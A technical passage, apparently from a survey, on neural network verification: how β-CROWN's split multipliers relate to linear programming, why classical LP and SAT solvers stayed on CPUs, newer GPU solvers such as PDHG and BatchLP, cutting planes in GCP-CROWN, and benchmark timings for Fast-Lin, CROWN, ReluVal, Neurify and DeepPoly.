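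The same argument works for a split neuron in any layer. After the backward pass goes through the ReLU, the coefficient on z_j is A_j·d_j. The pass subtracts β_j from this coefficient if the split was z_j ≥ 0, or adds β_j if it was z_j < 0, and then continues toward the input. Wang and colleagues note that this is a small change to existing CROWN code, and that a pass with fixed β takes the same order of computation as plain CROWN. They tune α and β together with 20 steps of Adam, an optimizer normally used to train networks. In their ablation tests, tuning β helped more than tuning α.

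*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended the multipliers to functions such as sine and to the multiplications inside language and vision models. These functions have no natural breaking point at zero, so the verifier may split at another value p. The derivation then gives −β(z − p) for the upper side and +β(z − p) for the lower side. The method became part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2023 and 2024 competitions.

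### Stopping early and contradictory splits

Every α between 0 and 1 and every β ≥ 0 gives a valid lower bound, so the optimizer does not have to converge. Starting from α = 1 in the first example, two steps of size 0.1 give α = 0.8 and then 0.6, with bounds of −0.1 and 0.3. The verifier can stop at 0.3, which is enough for a proof, although a bound of 0.5 is possible. For the same reason, a mistake in the gradient code could make bounds looser but could not produce a false proof, provided the clipping and the backward pass are correct. By contrast, if an LP solver that works by improving a feasible point stops early, its current value lies above the minimum of the linear program and so is not a safe lower bound.

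Completeness is harder to get. Xu and colleagues prove that branch-and-bound with plain bound propagation is incomplete on ReLU splits, using a tiny network:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x), with x between −1 and 1.

The task is to prove f ≥ 0, which holds because f is always 0. The two ReLUs are separate neurons, so splitting both gives four subdomains. When their inputs are both nonnegative or both negative, bound propagation correctly returns a lower bound of 0. The other two subdomains are empty because they require x to be negative and nonnegative at the same time, but bound propagation does not detect this. With the first neuron off and the second on, it computes f = 0 − x and returns −1. With the roles reversed, it computes f = x and again returns −1. No unstable neurons remain to split, so the verifier cannot prove f ≥ 0.

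One remedy is to use an LP solver to check whether such a subdomain contains any inputs. Xu and colleagues prove that checking every empty subdomain at the bottom of the search tree is enough for completeness. To keep the checks rare, their program solves linear programs only once it has more than 12,000 open subdomains.

Multipliers can replace this check. In the subdomain where the network computes −x, the split x < 0 adds a term βx. With β = 1 the two terms cancel, and the bound rises from −1 to 0, which proves the property there. When the conditions contradict each other by a margin, the effect is stronger. Suppose two neurons have inputs x and x − 0.5, and the splits demand x < 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0. Giving both the same multiplier adds

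βx − β(x − 0.5) = 0.5β,

which grows without limit as β increases. The bound will eventually become positive, and the verifier then discards the subdomain like any other.

A few gradient steps may not get that far. The verifier then keeps an empty subdomain longer than necessary, which wastes time but doesn't affect soundness. To prove completeness, Wang and colleagues consider the case where every unstable neuron is split. The bound is then a concave function of β, so every local maximum is global, and suitable step sizes guarantee convergence. They add that most real runs finish or time out before splitting every unstable neuron.

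### How tuned bounds compare with the linear program

If l and u stay fixed for all hidden neurons, the best possible α and β give exactly the minimum of the triangle linear program, split conditions included. The reason lies in the program's dual, which gives every constraint a nonnegative weight and uses the weighted sum as a lower bound. For an unstable neuron, the triangle has two lower edges, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. Giving them the weights 1 − α and α and adding them up yields

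a ≥ αz,

which is CROWN's lower line. So choosing α means choosing how to divide the weight between the two edges, and β is the weight on a split condition. By a standard theorem, the best dual bound of a linear program equals its minimum. Wang and colleagues use this to show that β-CROWN can match an LP solver without calling one. In the two-input example, the linear program's minimum is indeed 0.5.

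Tuning the slopes can also give a tighter bound than this linear program, because l and u can change too. They are computed by their own backward passes, which have their own slopes. A slope in an early layer affects the range of a later neuron, which changes that neuron's relaxation and so the final bound. Automatic differentiation computes the gradient through all of these steps. An LP solver cannot do the same, because treating l and u as variables would introduce products of variables, and the program would no longer be linear.

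Wang and colleagues compared these methods on 200 images per network. The table gives the percentage of images that each method proved robust for three of their networks, one trained on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, untuned | 1.0 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| Linear program, hidden bounds from CROWN | 3.5 | 24.0 | 21.5 |
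| CROWN, slopes and hidden bounds tuned together | 14.0 | 25.0 | 21.5 |
| Linear program, tuned hidden bounds | 14.0 | 25.0 | 21.5 |
| β-CROWN with branch-and-bound | 70.5 | 41.5 | 46.5 |
| Images that resisted an attack (upper limit) | 76.5 | 53.0 | 65.0 |

On the MNIST network, joint tuning verified four times as many images as the linear program with untuned hidden bounds. On the last network, it verified no more than plain CROWN. Once the hidden bounds were tuned, solving a linear program on top added nothing on any of the three networks. Branch-and-bound helped much more than tuning alone, so a tuned bound is valuable mainly because the verifier can compute it repeatedly during a search.

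However, joint tuning takes a lot of computation and memory. In principle, every hidden neuron needs its own slopes for all the layers before it. For the network in the previous section, with six hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, that comes to about 30 million slopes if every neuron is unstable. Wang and colleagues share slopes among the neurons of a layer, which would cut the number to about 30,000. Reverse mode also has to keep intermediate results in memory until it has used them. In the same network, the coefficient matrices for the hidden bounds would take roughly 120 megabytes per subdomain, or 48 gigabytes for a batch of 400, twice the memory of the GPU in these experiments. For most networks, Wang and colleagues' complete verifier computes the hidden bounds only once, before the first split, and then updates only the ranges of the neurons it splits, so the search can get through many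 more subdomains.

### What needed automatic differentiation?

A backward pass with fixed slopes needs no gradients. CROWN used this method in 2018, as did GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly written directly in NVIDIA's CUDA. But fixed slopes were not enough for a fast complete verifier. When Xu and colleagues turned off slope tuning but still ran batches on the GPU, their program was slightly slower than the LP-based baseline. With slope tuning but no batching, it was faster than the baseline on every test set.

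Tuning requires gradients, but when the hidden bounds are fixed, the formulas are short enough to derive by hand. In the example, the derivative with respect to β was −z₁ at the minimizing corner. Other researchers worked out their own update rules for the dual problem. One such GPU method, Lagrangian decomposition, solves each layer in closed form and can reach the same bound as the linear program. Wang and colleagues, who developed a competing method, report that Lagrangian decomposition typically takes hundreds of iterations and cannot easily be extended to also tune the hidden bounds.

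Automatic differentiation is hardest to replace in training and joint tuning. In both, the gradient has to pass through the computation of l and u at every layer, with a different formula for each kind of activation. A programmer could write that code by hand, as people did for backpropagation before tensor libraries existed, but would have to extend it for every new type of layer. Xu and colleagues point out that GPUPoly ran on GPUs, as their own verifier did, but its CUDA code would have needed manual work to produce the gradients for tuning.

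## Why did solvers stay on CPUs, and can they use GPUs now?

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that LP-based verifiers "cannot be accelerated on GPUs". This fairly described the solvers that verifiers used at the time, but it was too strong as a claim about linear programs, because tuning α and β amounts to solving a linear program on a GPU. General-purpose GPU solvers for linear programs appeared in 2023, and by 2026 some could solve hundreds of related programs at once.

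### Why the classical algorithms suit CPUs

The points that satisfy a linear program's constraints form a polyhedron, and at least one of its corners is optimal. The simplex method moves from corner to neighboring corner, improving the objective, until no neighbor is better. Each move, called a pivot, requires solving a few systems of linear equations. The solver keeps their matrix in factorized form and updates the factors after every pivot. Most entries are zero, so it stores only the nonzero entries and their positions, and has to read from scattered memory locations to combine them. It also has to finish each pivot before starting the next.

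The main alternative is an interior-point method, which moves through the inside of the polyhedron in fewer steps but factorizes a large sparse matrix at each one. Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, timed the basic operations on a CPU and a GPU with data from 383 linear programs. Multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector was usually faster on the GPU, by a factor of more than 100 on some of the largest problems. Cholesky factorization gained much less, and the related LDLᵀ factorization gained almost nothing on average. Factorization also uses a lot of memory, which is scarce on GPUs. A typical problem took up 5 megabytes, and factorizing it by Cholesky needed another 481.

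Simplex has a further advantage in branch-and-bound. When a solver splits a subdomain, each half has almost the same linear program as its parent, with one or two bounds changed. Simplex can therefore start from the parent's optimal corner, and a few pivots are often enough to reach the new optimum. A MIP solver relies on these warm starts at thousands of nodes. In *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP*, Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026) give warm starts and the time it takes to move data between the CPU and the GPU as among the reasons many people doubted that GPU methods could help MIP solvers.

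Logic solvers are even less regular. Modern SAT solvers, which decide whether some true/false assignment satisfies a formula, mostly use conflict-driven clause learning. Two neurons show how it works. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let the neurons have inputs

z₁ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 and z₂ = 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 3.

Either input can be positive, but not both, because their sum is 4x₁ − 6, which is at most −2. A solver that assumes both neurons are active reaches a contradiction. It then records a clause, "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is inactive", and never tries that combination again anywhere in the search. If it later assumes that neuron 1 is active, the clause immediately makes neuron 2 inactive, which may trigger other clauses.

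On a large formula, the solver follows such chains through many clauses of different lengths, scattered across memory. GPU threads working on these clauses would read distant addresses and take different branches, both of which would slow the GPU considerably. *TurboSAT* (2025) describes conflict-driven search as inherently sequential.

An SMT solver combines this kind of search with a procedure for arithmetic, often simplex. Reluplex has the same structure. It uses simplex to find values that satisfy the linear constraints, then looks for ReLUs whose output does not match their input and repairs them one at a time with more pivots. If a ReLU needs repeated repairs, Reluplex splits it into two cases. It therefore has both the sequential pivots of simplex and the irregular branching of a logic solver. Its successor, Marabou, has stayed on the CPU. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*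 (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses Marabou as its example of a CPU-based, SMT-based verifier and α,β-CROWN as its GPU-based example.

These solvers did run in parallel, but on many CPU cores. Marabou has a split-and-conquer mode that divides the input region into pieces and gives each piece to a separate worker with a time limit. If a worker runs out of time, Marabou splits its piece again and sets a longer limit for the new pieces. Every worker runs its own search, with its own pivots and case splits. This suits CPU cores, which can each execute different instructions at the same time, whereas the 32 threads in a GPU warp have to execute the same instruction.

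### Linear programming without factorizations

First-order methods avoid factorization altogether. The most successful one for linear programs is the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), and an example from the previous section shows how it works. After a split, the verifier had to minimize 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5 over the box from −1 to 1, subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. With a multiplier β ≥ 0 on the constraint, this becomes a search for the point that minimizes over x and maximizes over β the expression

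0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5 − β(x₁ + x₂).

PDHG alternates between two updates:

1. Move x a small step downhill, then clip each coordinate back to its range.
2. Move β a small step uphill, evaluating the constraint at 2·(new x) − (old x), and set β to 0 if it has become negative.

The second update looks slightly ahead of the new x. Lu and Yang show that without this correction the values can spiral away from the solution. With both step sizes at 0.5, the example runs as follows:

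| Step | x₁ | x₂ | β | Lower bound from β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

The next step changes nothing, so the method has converged. In a larger problem, each iteration multiplies one vector by the constraint matrix and another by its transpose, then clips the results. GPUs do these operations well.

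Plain PDHG is too slow for general use. Within 100,000 iterations it solved only 113 of the 383 test problems to a relative accuracy of 10⁻⁴. A version with restarts, rescaling and adaptive step sizes solved 371. To an accuracy of 10⁻⁸, the count rose from 48 to 334. Researchers made these improvements on CPUs, in a solver called PDLP, before anyone moved it to a GPU. Lu and Yang give the dates:

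- 2021: the first version of PDLP, a research program for CPUs.
- 2022: a multithreaded CPU version from Google.
- November 2023: cuPDLP, the first version for GPUs.
- February to April 2024: the solvers COPT, HiGHS and FICO Xpress add versions of PDLP, and NVIDIA includes a GPU version in its cuOpt package.
- October 2024: Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, announces that it will add PDLP.
- March 2025: NVIDIA announces that it will release its version as open source.

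The speedups are moderate. On problems that had not gone through presolve, the clean-up stage that commercial solvers run first, a GPU successor to cuPDLP was 5.7 times as fast as Gurobi on medium-sized problems and 4.6 times as fast on large ones, at an accuracy of 10⁻⁴. After Gurobi's presolve, cuPDLP was about level with Gurobi's best method. At 10⁻⁸ it was slower than Gurobi's interior-point method, though it still did well against simplex. The GPU in these tests had about 100 times the CPU's peak arithmetic speed and 15 times its memory bandwidth, and it cost much more. A newer GPU solver, *H-PDLP* (2026), is competitive with the CPU and GPU solvers in its tests, but still lags mainly at stricter accuracy.

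### Batches of linear programs

These solvers were designed to solve one very large linear program at a time. A verifier needs to solve many smaller ones that share most of their data. Blin and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, adapted PDHG to this case in a solver called BatchLP. It solves N linear programs with the same constraint matrix by storing their variables as the N columns of one array. Each iteration then multiplies a matrix by a matrix instead of by a vector. On one test problem, this multiplication took the same time for 512 columns as for 32.

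Branch-and-bound on a ReLU network can meet the requirement of a shared matrix. The MIP encoding gives each unstable neuron a variable p, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not, and adds the constraints

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u·p,  a ≤ z − l(1 − p).

Setting p = 1 forces a = z, and setting p = 0 forces a = 0. If p can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle relaxation again. To split a neuron, the solver changes only the range of p, and the matrix stays the same.

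Blin and colleagues tested BatchLP on verification problems, but only to tighten bounds, not to run a full search. They minimized and maximized each variable in turn, much as Ehlers had done for hidden neurons in 2017. On average, BatchLP was 25.7 times as fast as Gurobi's dual simplex on a single thread. They point out that 26 CPU cores with perfect scaling would match this, and their machine had 56. Real scaling is worse, though; in their test on auction problems, dual simplex was only 2.3 times as fast on 64 threads as on 8.

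That other test was of strong branching, where a solver tries every candidate split and solves the linear programs for both halves. BatchLP was between 12 and 489 times as fast as dual simplex on eight threads, depending on the type of problem. MIP solvers normally cut strong branching short because it takes so long, so a GPU could let them run it in full. For the standard MIPLIB collection, Blin and colleagues list some instances where BatchLP was competitive, but dual simplex on 28 threads, with a cap of 200 pivots per program, was faster on all the others.

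Blin and colleagues credit the idea of batched LP solving on GPUs to Nair and colleagues, who in 2020 used a different first-order method to collect training data for a machine-learning model of branching. So when Wang and colleagues claimed that LP-based methods could not run on GPUs, a counterexample already existed. But verifiers could not easily have switched to that solver, because it was part of a research project on something else.

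Later work applies batched solving to the search itself. For optimization problems with piecewise-linear functions, *B³-PWL* (2026) solves the linear programs of ordinary search nodes in batches on a GPU. It credits α,β-CROWN with pioneering GPU branch-and-bound in verification.

### How close is this to tuning α and β?

If the hidden bounds l and u are fixed, BatchLP and β-CROWN both search for the minimum of the triangle linear program. Both use matrix products and clipping, and both work on many subdomains at once. In the small example above, they differ mainly in how they choose x. PDHG moves x by a small step, whereas β-CROWN sets x to the corner of the box that minimizes the current expression.

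The difference is larger in a deep network. A linear program has separate variables for every neuron, and its constraints connect only neighboring layers, so each PDHG iteration can carry information across at most one layer. In a 20-layer network, it takes about 20 iterations for the property at the output to affect the input variables. CROWN's backward pass eliminates the hidden variables by substitution and crosses all 20 layers at once.

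CROWN also returns a valid bound whenever it stops, whereas PDHG satisfies the constraints only once it has converged. After the first step in the table, x₁ + x₂ is −1, which violates the constraint, so a solver that checks for convergence would report the problem as unsolved. Yet β = 1 already gives a lower bound of 0.5, which is enough for a proof. As in β-CROWN, any permitted multipliers give a valid lower bound if every variable has a finite range. Verifiers always have such ranges, so, rounding errors aside, they could get valid bounds from an unfinished PDHG run. Blin and colleagues took the simpler precaution of tightening one tolerance to 10⁻⁸, adding a safety margin to each bound and ignoring improvements smaller than 10⁻⁴.

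The shared matrix is a more serious restriction. The values of l and u appear in the matrix, so BatchLP cannot give each subdomain its own hidden bounds or tune those bounds together with the final one. Bound propagation can do both. Blin and colleagues did not compare BatchLP with a bound-propagation verifier, so it is unclear how much these differences matter in practice.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, did test general LP solvers inside α,β-CROWN. Their own method tightens the hidden bounds in each subdomain by using the splits and the property as linear constraints, which means solving a small linear program for each bound. With a single constraint, this needs no gradient steps. In the example, the bound is

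1.5 − |0.5 − β| − |1.5 − β|,

whose graph is made of straight pieces that meet at β = 0.5 and β = 1.5. Its slope is 2 before the first bend, 0 between them and −2 after the second, so the maximum starts at 0.5. The program finds it by sorting the bends and checking where the slope stops being positive. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A GPU can do this for many neurons and subdomains in parallel.

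On one hard ACAS Xu problem, this took 0.0028 seconds, about 880 times faster than the 2.47 seconds for Gurobi's dual simplex with a limit of ten iterations. The average errors were similar. It is unclear what the times refer to, because the paper gives them per "round" in one place and per "call" in another. It also reports 30 million calls, which would take more than two years at 2.47 seconds each, so a timed call probably covers a whole batch.

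PDLP did worse than Gurobi in the same test. It failed to return a valid bound in 81% of cases with a limit of 1 iteration, 48% with 10 and 38% with 20. This is weak evidence against GPU solvers. Zhou and colleagues describe Google's PDLP as GPU-based, but Lu and Yang list it as CPU software. Twenty iterations are also very few for a method that often needs thousands. The test counted a case as a failure when the solver reported "not solved", although its multipliers might have given a usable bound. The test does show that an off-the-shelf solver is a poor fit for millions of tiny linear programs, and that a few lines of specialized GPU code can replace it.

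### SAT solvers on GPUs

SAT solvers have moved only partly to GPUs. *GpuShareSat* (2020) leaves the conflict-driven search on CPU threads almost unchanged and uses the GPU to decide which learned clauses the threads should share. ParaFROST uses the GPU to simplify the formula, for example by eliminating variables, before a conventional search on the CPU. According to *GaloisSAT* (2026), simplification helps less on hard formulas that do not simplify much, where the CPU still does most of the work.

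Another group of solvers replaces the search with something closer to neural network training. They let each variable take values between true and false, define a smooth measure of how badly an assignment violates the formula, and reduce it by gradient steps from many starting points. *Massively Parallel Continuous Local Search for Hybrid SAT Solving on GPUs* (Cen, Zhang and Fong, 2023) introduced FastFourierSAT, a solver of this type. A successor written in JAX, *Accelerated Fourier SAT (AFSAT)* (2026), matched or beat it on the same benchmarks. TurboSAT combines the two approaches by using gradient descent on the GPU to find promising partial assignments, from which a CPU solver continues the search. *GaloisSAT* reports a twofold speedup over CaDiCaL, a leading CPU solver, by a measure that penalizes timeouts.

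Gradient search can find a satisfying assignment but cannot prove that none exists. In verification, a satisfying assignment is a counterexample, so gradient search serves as an attack. To prove a property, a SAT-based verifier has to show that the formula has no satisfying assignment, and the part of the solver that does this still runs mostly on CPUs.

### What CPU solvers do inside GPU verifiers

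The classical solvers have one technique that early GPU verifiers lacked. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that every real solution satisfies but some points of the relaxation do not. Take the two neurons from the start of this section, with inputs between −7 and 1, and try to prove that

f = 1.25 − a₁ − a₂

is positive. It is, because only one neuron can be active at a time and neither output exceeds 1. The triangle relaxation gives a ≤ (z + 7)/8 for each neuron. Adding these up yields a₁ + a₂ ≤ (4x₁ + 8)/8, which can be as high as 1.5, so the lower bound on f is −0.25 and the proof fails. In the MIP encoding, the learned clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is inactive" becomes the cut

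p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1.

Since u = 1, each output satisfies a ≤ p. Together with the cut, this gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1, so f ≥ 0.25 and the property holds without splitting. Without the cut, branch-and-bound with the original hidden bounds needs two splits.

β-CROWN could not use such cuts because its bounds contain no p variables, and a cut may also involve neurons from several layers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, extended the backward pass to include them. Their method, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut a multiplier, just as β-CROWN does for each split, and any nonnegative value produces a valid bound.

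The cuts come from CPLEX, a commercial MIP solver that runs on the CPU. Zhang and colleagues switched off its branching so that it only looks for cuts. Meanwhile, the GPU runs branch-and-bound without waiting for CPLEX, collecting any new cuts at each iteration and using them from then on. Since the cuts hold for the whole input region, they are valid in every subdomain. The verifier also changes its search order to handle the easiest subdomains first, leaving the hard ones until better cuts arrive.

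The table compares this method with others on the three CIFAR-10 networks from earlier, with 100 properties per network and a one-hour limit. Each entry gives the average time and the share of timeouts.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet, an older MIP-based verifier | 2,850 s, 68% | 2,417 s, 46% | 2,302 s, 40% |
| Gurobi's MIP solver with hidden bounds from α-CROWN | 336 s, 3% | 204 s, 0% | 77 s, 0% |
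| β-CROWN | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |
| GCP-CROWN | 4.1 s, 0% | 3.0 s, 0% | 3.9 s, 0% |

On the Base network, cuts reduced the average number of branches from about 208,000 to 2,600. The second row is at least as interesting. With tight hidden bounds, a general MIP solver on a CPU finished as many of these problems as β-CROWN, or more, though it took longer. MIPplanet did far worse, so much of the apparent weakness of MIP solvers may have come from the bounds they were given. (Its times come from earlier work, so differences in machines and solver versions probably contributed too.)

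The MIP solver fell behind on harder networks. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, CNN-B-Adv, it verified 27% of the images with a ten-minute limit per image. β-CROWN verified 46.5%, and GCP-CROWN reached 48.5% with a limit of 200 seconds. Zhang and colleagues note that three benchmarks in the 2021 competition had networks small enough for a MIP solver to handle directly. α,β-CROWN can use a MIP solver for networks this small.

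More recent verifiers produce some of their cuts during the GPU search. When a verifier proves a subdomain, no counterexample can satisfy that combination of splits, so the verifier can rule out the combination elsewhere, much as a SAT solver learns a clause. BICCOS, an addition to α,β-CROWN, turns such combinations into cuts. In the tests of *Clip-and-Verify*, β-CROWN verified 47% of the images on CNN-B-Adv, GCP-CROWN with cuts from CPLEX verified 49.5%, and BICCOS verified 51%. The cutting-plane code still handles properties one at a time, which adds overhead on tasks such as 100-class image classification, where each image has 99 properties. NeuralSAT uses clause learning directly and combines it with bound propagation on a GPU.

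Some of the information a CPU solver derives is harder to transfer. Davis and colleagues added a step to both Marabou and α,β-CROWN that tests a few splits before choosing one. If a neuron is active on both sides of a trial split, it must be active in the whole subdomain, and Marabou can record this for later use. Davis and colleagues left that feature out of α,β-CROWN because tighter hidden bounds can make CROWN's final bound looser. For example, if a neuron ranges from −2 to 2.1, the area rule sets the lower slope to 1. If tighter bounds lower the upper end to 1.9, the rule sets the slope to 0, which may be the worse choice for the property being verified.

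## How fast was bound propagation before it ran on GPUs?

Bound propagation was already much faster than the solvers when both ran on CPUs. In 2018 and early 2019, several groups published bound propagation tools that ran on CPUs, in some cases on a single core. Their results are the best available measure of how much speed came from the algorithm alone.

### Fast-Lin and CROWN on a single core

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, the forerunner of CROWN. Fast-Lin encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). To measure robustness, it tries up to 15 values of ε for each image, searching for the largest at which its bounds still prove that the label cannot change.

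Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with three slower methods on networks that classify MNIST digits. The first uses Fast-Lin's bounds for the hidden neurons and solves a linear program only for the output. The second solves linear programs for every neuron. The third is Reluplex, which finds the exact ε at which the label first changes. All of them ran in a single thread on a 2.0 GHz Intel Xeon. Fast-Lin was written in Python, while the linear programs were solved with Gurobi, a highly optimized commercial solver, so any advantage from the software went to the linear programming methods.

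Each cell below gives the average ε and the time per image, over 100 images. A dash means the method was too slow to run.

| Layers × neurons | Fast-Lin | LP at the output | LP at every neuron | Reluplex (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | 0.0309, 3.3 ms | 0.0319, 0.23 s | 0.0319, 1.9 s | 0.0777, 38 s |
| 3 × 20 | 0.0229, 6.1 ms | 0.0241, 0.29 s | 0.0246, 7.2 s | 0.0682, 11.6 hours |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.0308, 0.16 s | 0.0339, 20.8 s | – | – |
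| 3 × 1,024 | 0.0222, 1.1 s | 0.0243, 52.7 s | – | – |

Fast-Lin was nearly 12,000 times as fast as Reluplex on the first network and almost 7 million times as fast on the second. But Fast-Lin gave only a lower bound on the largest safe ε, whereas Reluplex found the exact value, which was 2.5 to 3 times as high.

The linear programs are a fairer comparison because they also certify an ε from a relaxation. On the two larger networks, solving a linear program at the output raised the certified ε by about 10% and took 47 to 133 times as long. The abstract reports speedups of 33 to 14,000 times over LP-based methods. The 14,000 figure comes from the 3 × 20 network, with a linear program solved at every neuron and a limit on the total change across all pixels.

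Zhang and colleagues ran the CROWN experiments on the same networks and images, using one thread on a 2.0 GHz Skylake server. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, choosing the lower slopes separately raised the certified ε from 0.00134 to 0.00169 and the time per image from 9 to 17 seconds. A network with more than 10,000 neurons took about a minute. Reluplex could not verify an MNIST network with even 100 neurons in reasonable time.

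### Where the speed comes from

An LP solver treats every hidden activation as an unknown and improves a solution over a number of steps that isn't known in advance. Fast-Lin and CROWN instead eliminate the hidden activations layer by layer and compute the minimum with a closed formula, so the calculation takes a fixed number of multiplications.

The layer structure also lets the program bound many neurons together. For a layer of 1,024 neurons, an LP-based method has to solve 2,048 linear programs, one for each lower and upper bound, while Fast-Lin bounds the whole layer with a few matrix products. Weng and colleagues add that Fast-Lin bounds all output classes at once, whereas the LP method needs a separate solve for each class.

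Parallel lines further reduce the work because a neuron's lower and upper bounds then differ only in their constants, so one set of matrix products serves for both. The slopes also do not depend on later layers, so the program can store some products and reuse them. CROWN can do neither when it chooses the lower slopes separately, which probably explains why it took about twice as long.

All this works on any processor. Zhang and colleagues note that a standard CPU library could have automatically spread their matrix products over several cores, but they limited it to one thread to keep the comparison fair.

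### What exact linear programs bought

Results on the small networks in the table suggest that solving the linear programs exactly gains little. On the 2 × 20 network, solving them at every neuron took about 600 times as long as Fast-Lin and raised the certified ε by 3%, although the true limit was 150% higher.

Salman and colleagues saw the same on much larger networks, with both ordinary and robust training. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the triangle relaxation exactly, and most of the gap between certified and harmful perturbations remained. The relaxation itself therefore causes most of the looseness, so for a single bound, a verifier loses little by replacing the exact solver with a quick approximation.

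A better relaxation can help more than a better solver. The triangle relaxation treats a neuron's input z as a single number, although z is a weighted sum of many earlier values. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives a tighter relaxation that uses these values. Its fast propagation algorithm verified more than solving the triangle linear program exactly could.

Small improvements can still matter in branch-and-bound, where a slightly better bound may let the verifier discard a subdomain that would otherwise need many more splits. The GPU verifier in *Fast and Complete* was slightly slower than its LP-based baseline until Xu and colleagues turned on slope tuning. So the CPU results show that an approximate bound computed once is nearly as good as the linear program's, but they don't show that fixed slopes are good enough for branch-and-bound.

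### Exact answers on the aircraft networks

Two other CPU tools did run a search to determine, like Reluplex, whether a property holds or has a counterexample. The first was ReluVal, from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018). It carries linear functions of the input forward through the network. At an unstable ReLU it usually replaces them with plain numbers, which loses the connection between neurons. If the bound is too loose, ReluVal halves the input box along one coordinate and repeats the analysis on each half.

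The same group soon replaced ReluVal with Neurify, described in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018). Neurify keeps a linear function at unstable ReLUs as well as stable ones, using the same parallel lines as Fast-Lin. On the toy network y = −a₁ − a₂, ReluVal gets only the interval bound of −8 before it splits the input, while Neurify gets −4 in one pass, as CROWN does.

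ReluVal and Neurify were written in C, and both round their bounds outward so that floating-point errors cannot produce a false proof. ReluVal ran on a server with 16 CPU cores and Neurify on one with 8. The table gives total times in seconds for four of the fifteen ACAS Xu properties and for the whole set. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify |
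|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 443,561 | 14,603 | 459 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 16,492 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 2,556 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| All fifteen | – | over 1,513,000 | 177,844 | 19,301 |

The speedups vary enormously. ReluVal was almost 25,000 times as fast as Reluplex on property 12 and about equally fast on property 2. Its paper reports an average speedup of 200, but over the whole set the total time fell only by a factor of at least 8.5, because a few hard properties take up most of it. For Neurify, Wang, Pei and colleagues give a speedup of 5,000 over Reluplex, as an average in one place and as a maximum in another. By total time, the factor is at least 78. (Both factors are minimums because Reluplex timed out on four properties.)

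Some of this speed came from extra cores. ReluVal's subdomains are independent, so it can check them on different cores, and its paper presents this as an advantage over Reluplex. If Reluplex used one core and ReluVal made full use of 16, the cores alone could explain a factor of 8.5, but not the factors in the thousands on single properties. The same adjustment for 8 cores would reduce Neurify's factor of 78 to about 10. Neurify's comparison also mixes machines, since its times for Reluplex and ReluVal exactly match those in the earlier paper.

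Tests within ReluVal show speedups that came entirely from the algorithm. Replacing plain intervals with linear functions cut its running time by 99.99%, and choosing which input's range to halve by that input's estimated influence on the output saved up to 96%.

Reluplex was not exact either. Because of rounding errors, it reported counterexamples to property 2 for two networks that have none. The ReluVal comparison leaves those networks out.

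Halving input ranges works well for networks with five inputs but badly for those with hundreds, because splitting every range once gives 32 boxes for ACAS Xu and 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images safe when each pixel could change by 1, and 721 when it could change by 2. For larger changes, the share proved safe fell quickly toward zero and more runs timed out. The ReluVal paper already suggests a GPU version to reduce timeouts.

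Neurify instead splits unstable neurons, starting with those that have the largest effect on the output. It then uses an LP solver on each subdomain. The linear program is much smaller than the one in the triangle relaxation because bound propagation has already removed the hidden activations, leaving only the input variables, their ranges, the property and the split conditions. β-CROWN later handled split conditions with multipliers, without an LP solver.

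### DeepPoly and nnenum

Singh, Gehr and colleagues developed DeepPoly from program analysis in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). Like CROWN, it keeps only one lower line per unstable ReLU. Keeping both lower edges of the triangle would give tighter bounds, but each substitution would then have two lines to choose from, so the number of constraints could reach about a million after going back through 20 unstable neurons.

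Unlike Fast-Lin, DeepPoly runs in parallel and handles large convolutional networks. Singh and colleagues report that it gives tighter results than Fast-Lin and two earlier systems. It also guards against rounding errors, which they note Fast-Lin and Reluplex do not. Like CROWN, DeepPoly is incomplete.

These methods could handle large networks. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepZ, an earlier system that verified 97% of the test cases on a network with 88,500 hidden units. Training strongly affects how much such bounds can prove. On a 3 × 1,024 MNIST network, Fast-Lin certified an average ε of 0.022 after ordinary training and 0.173 after training on adversarial examples.

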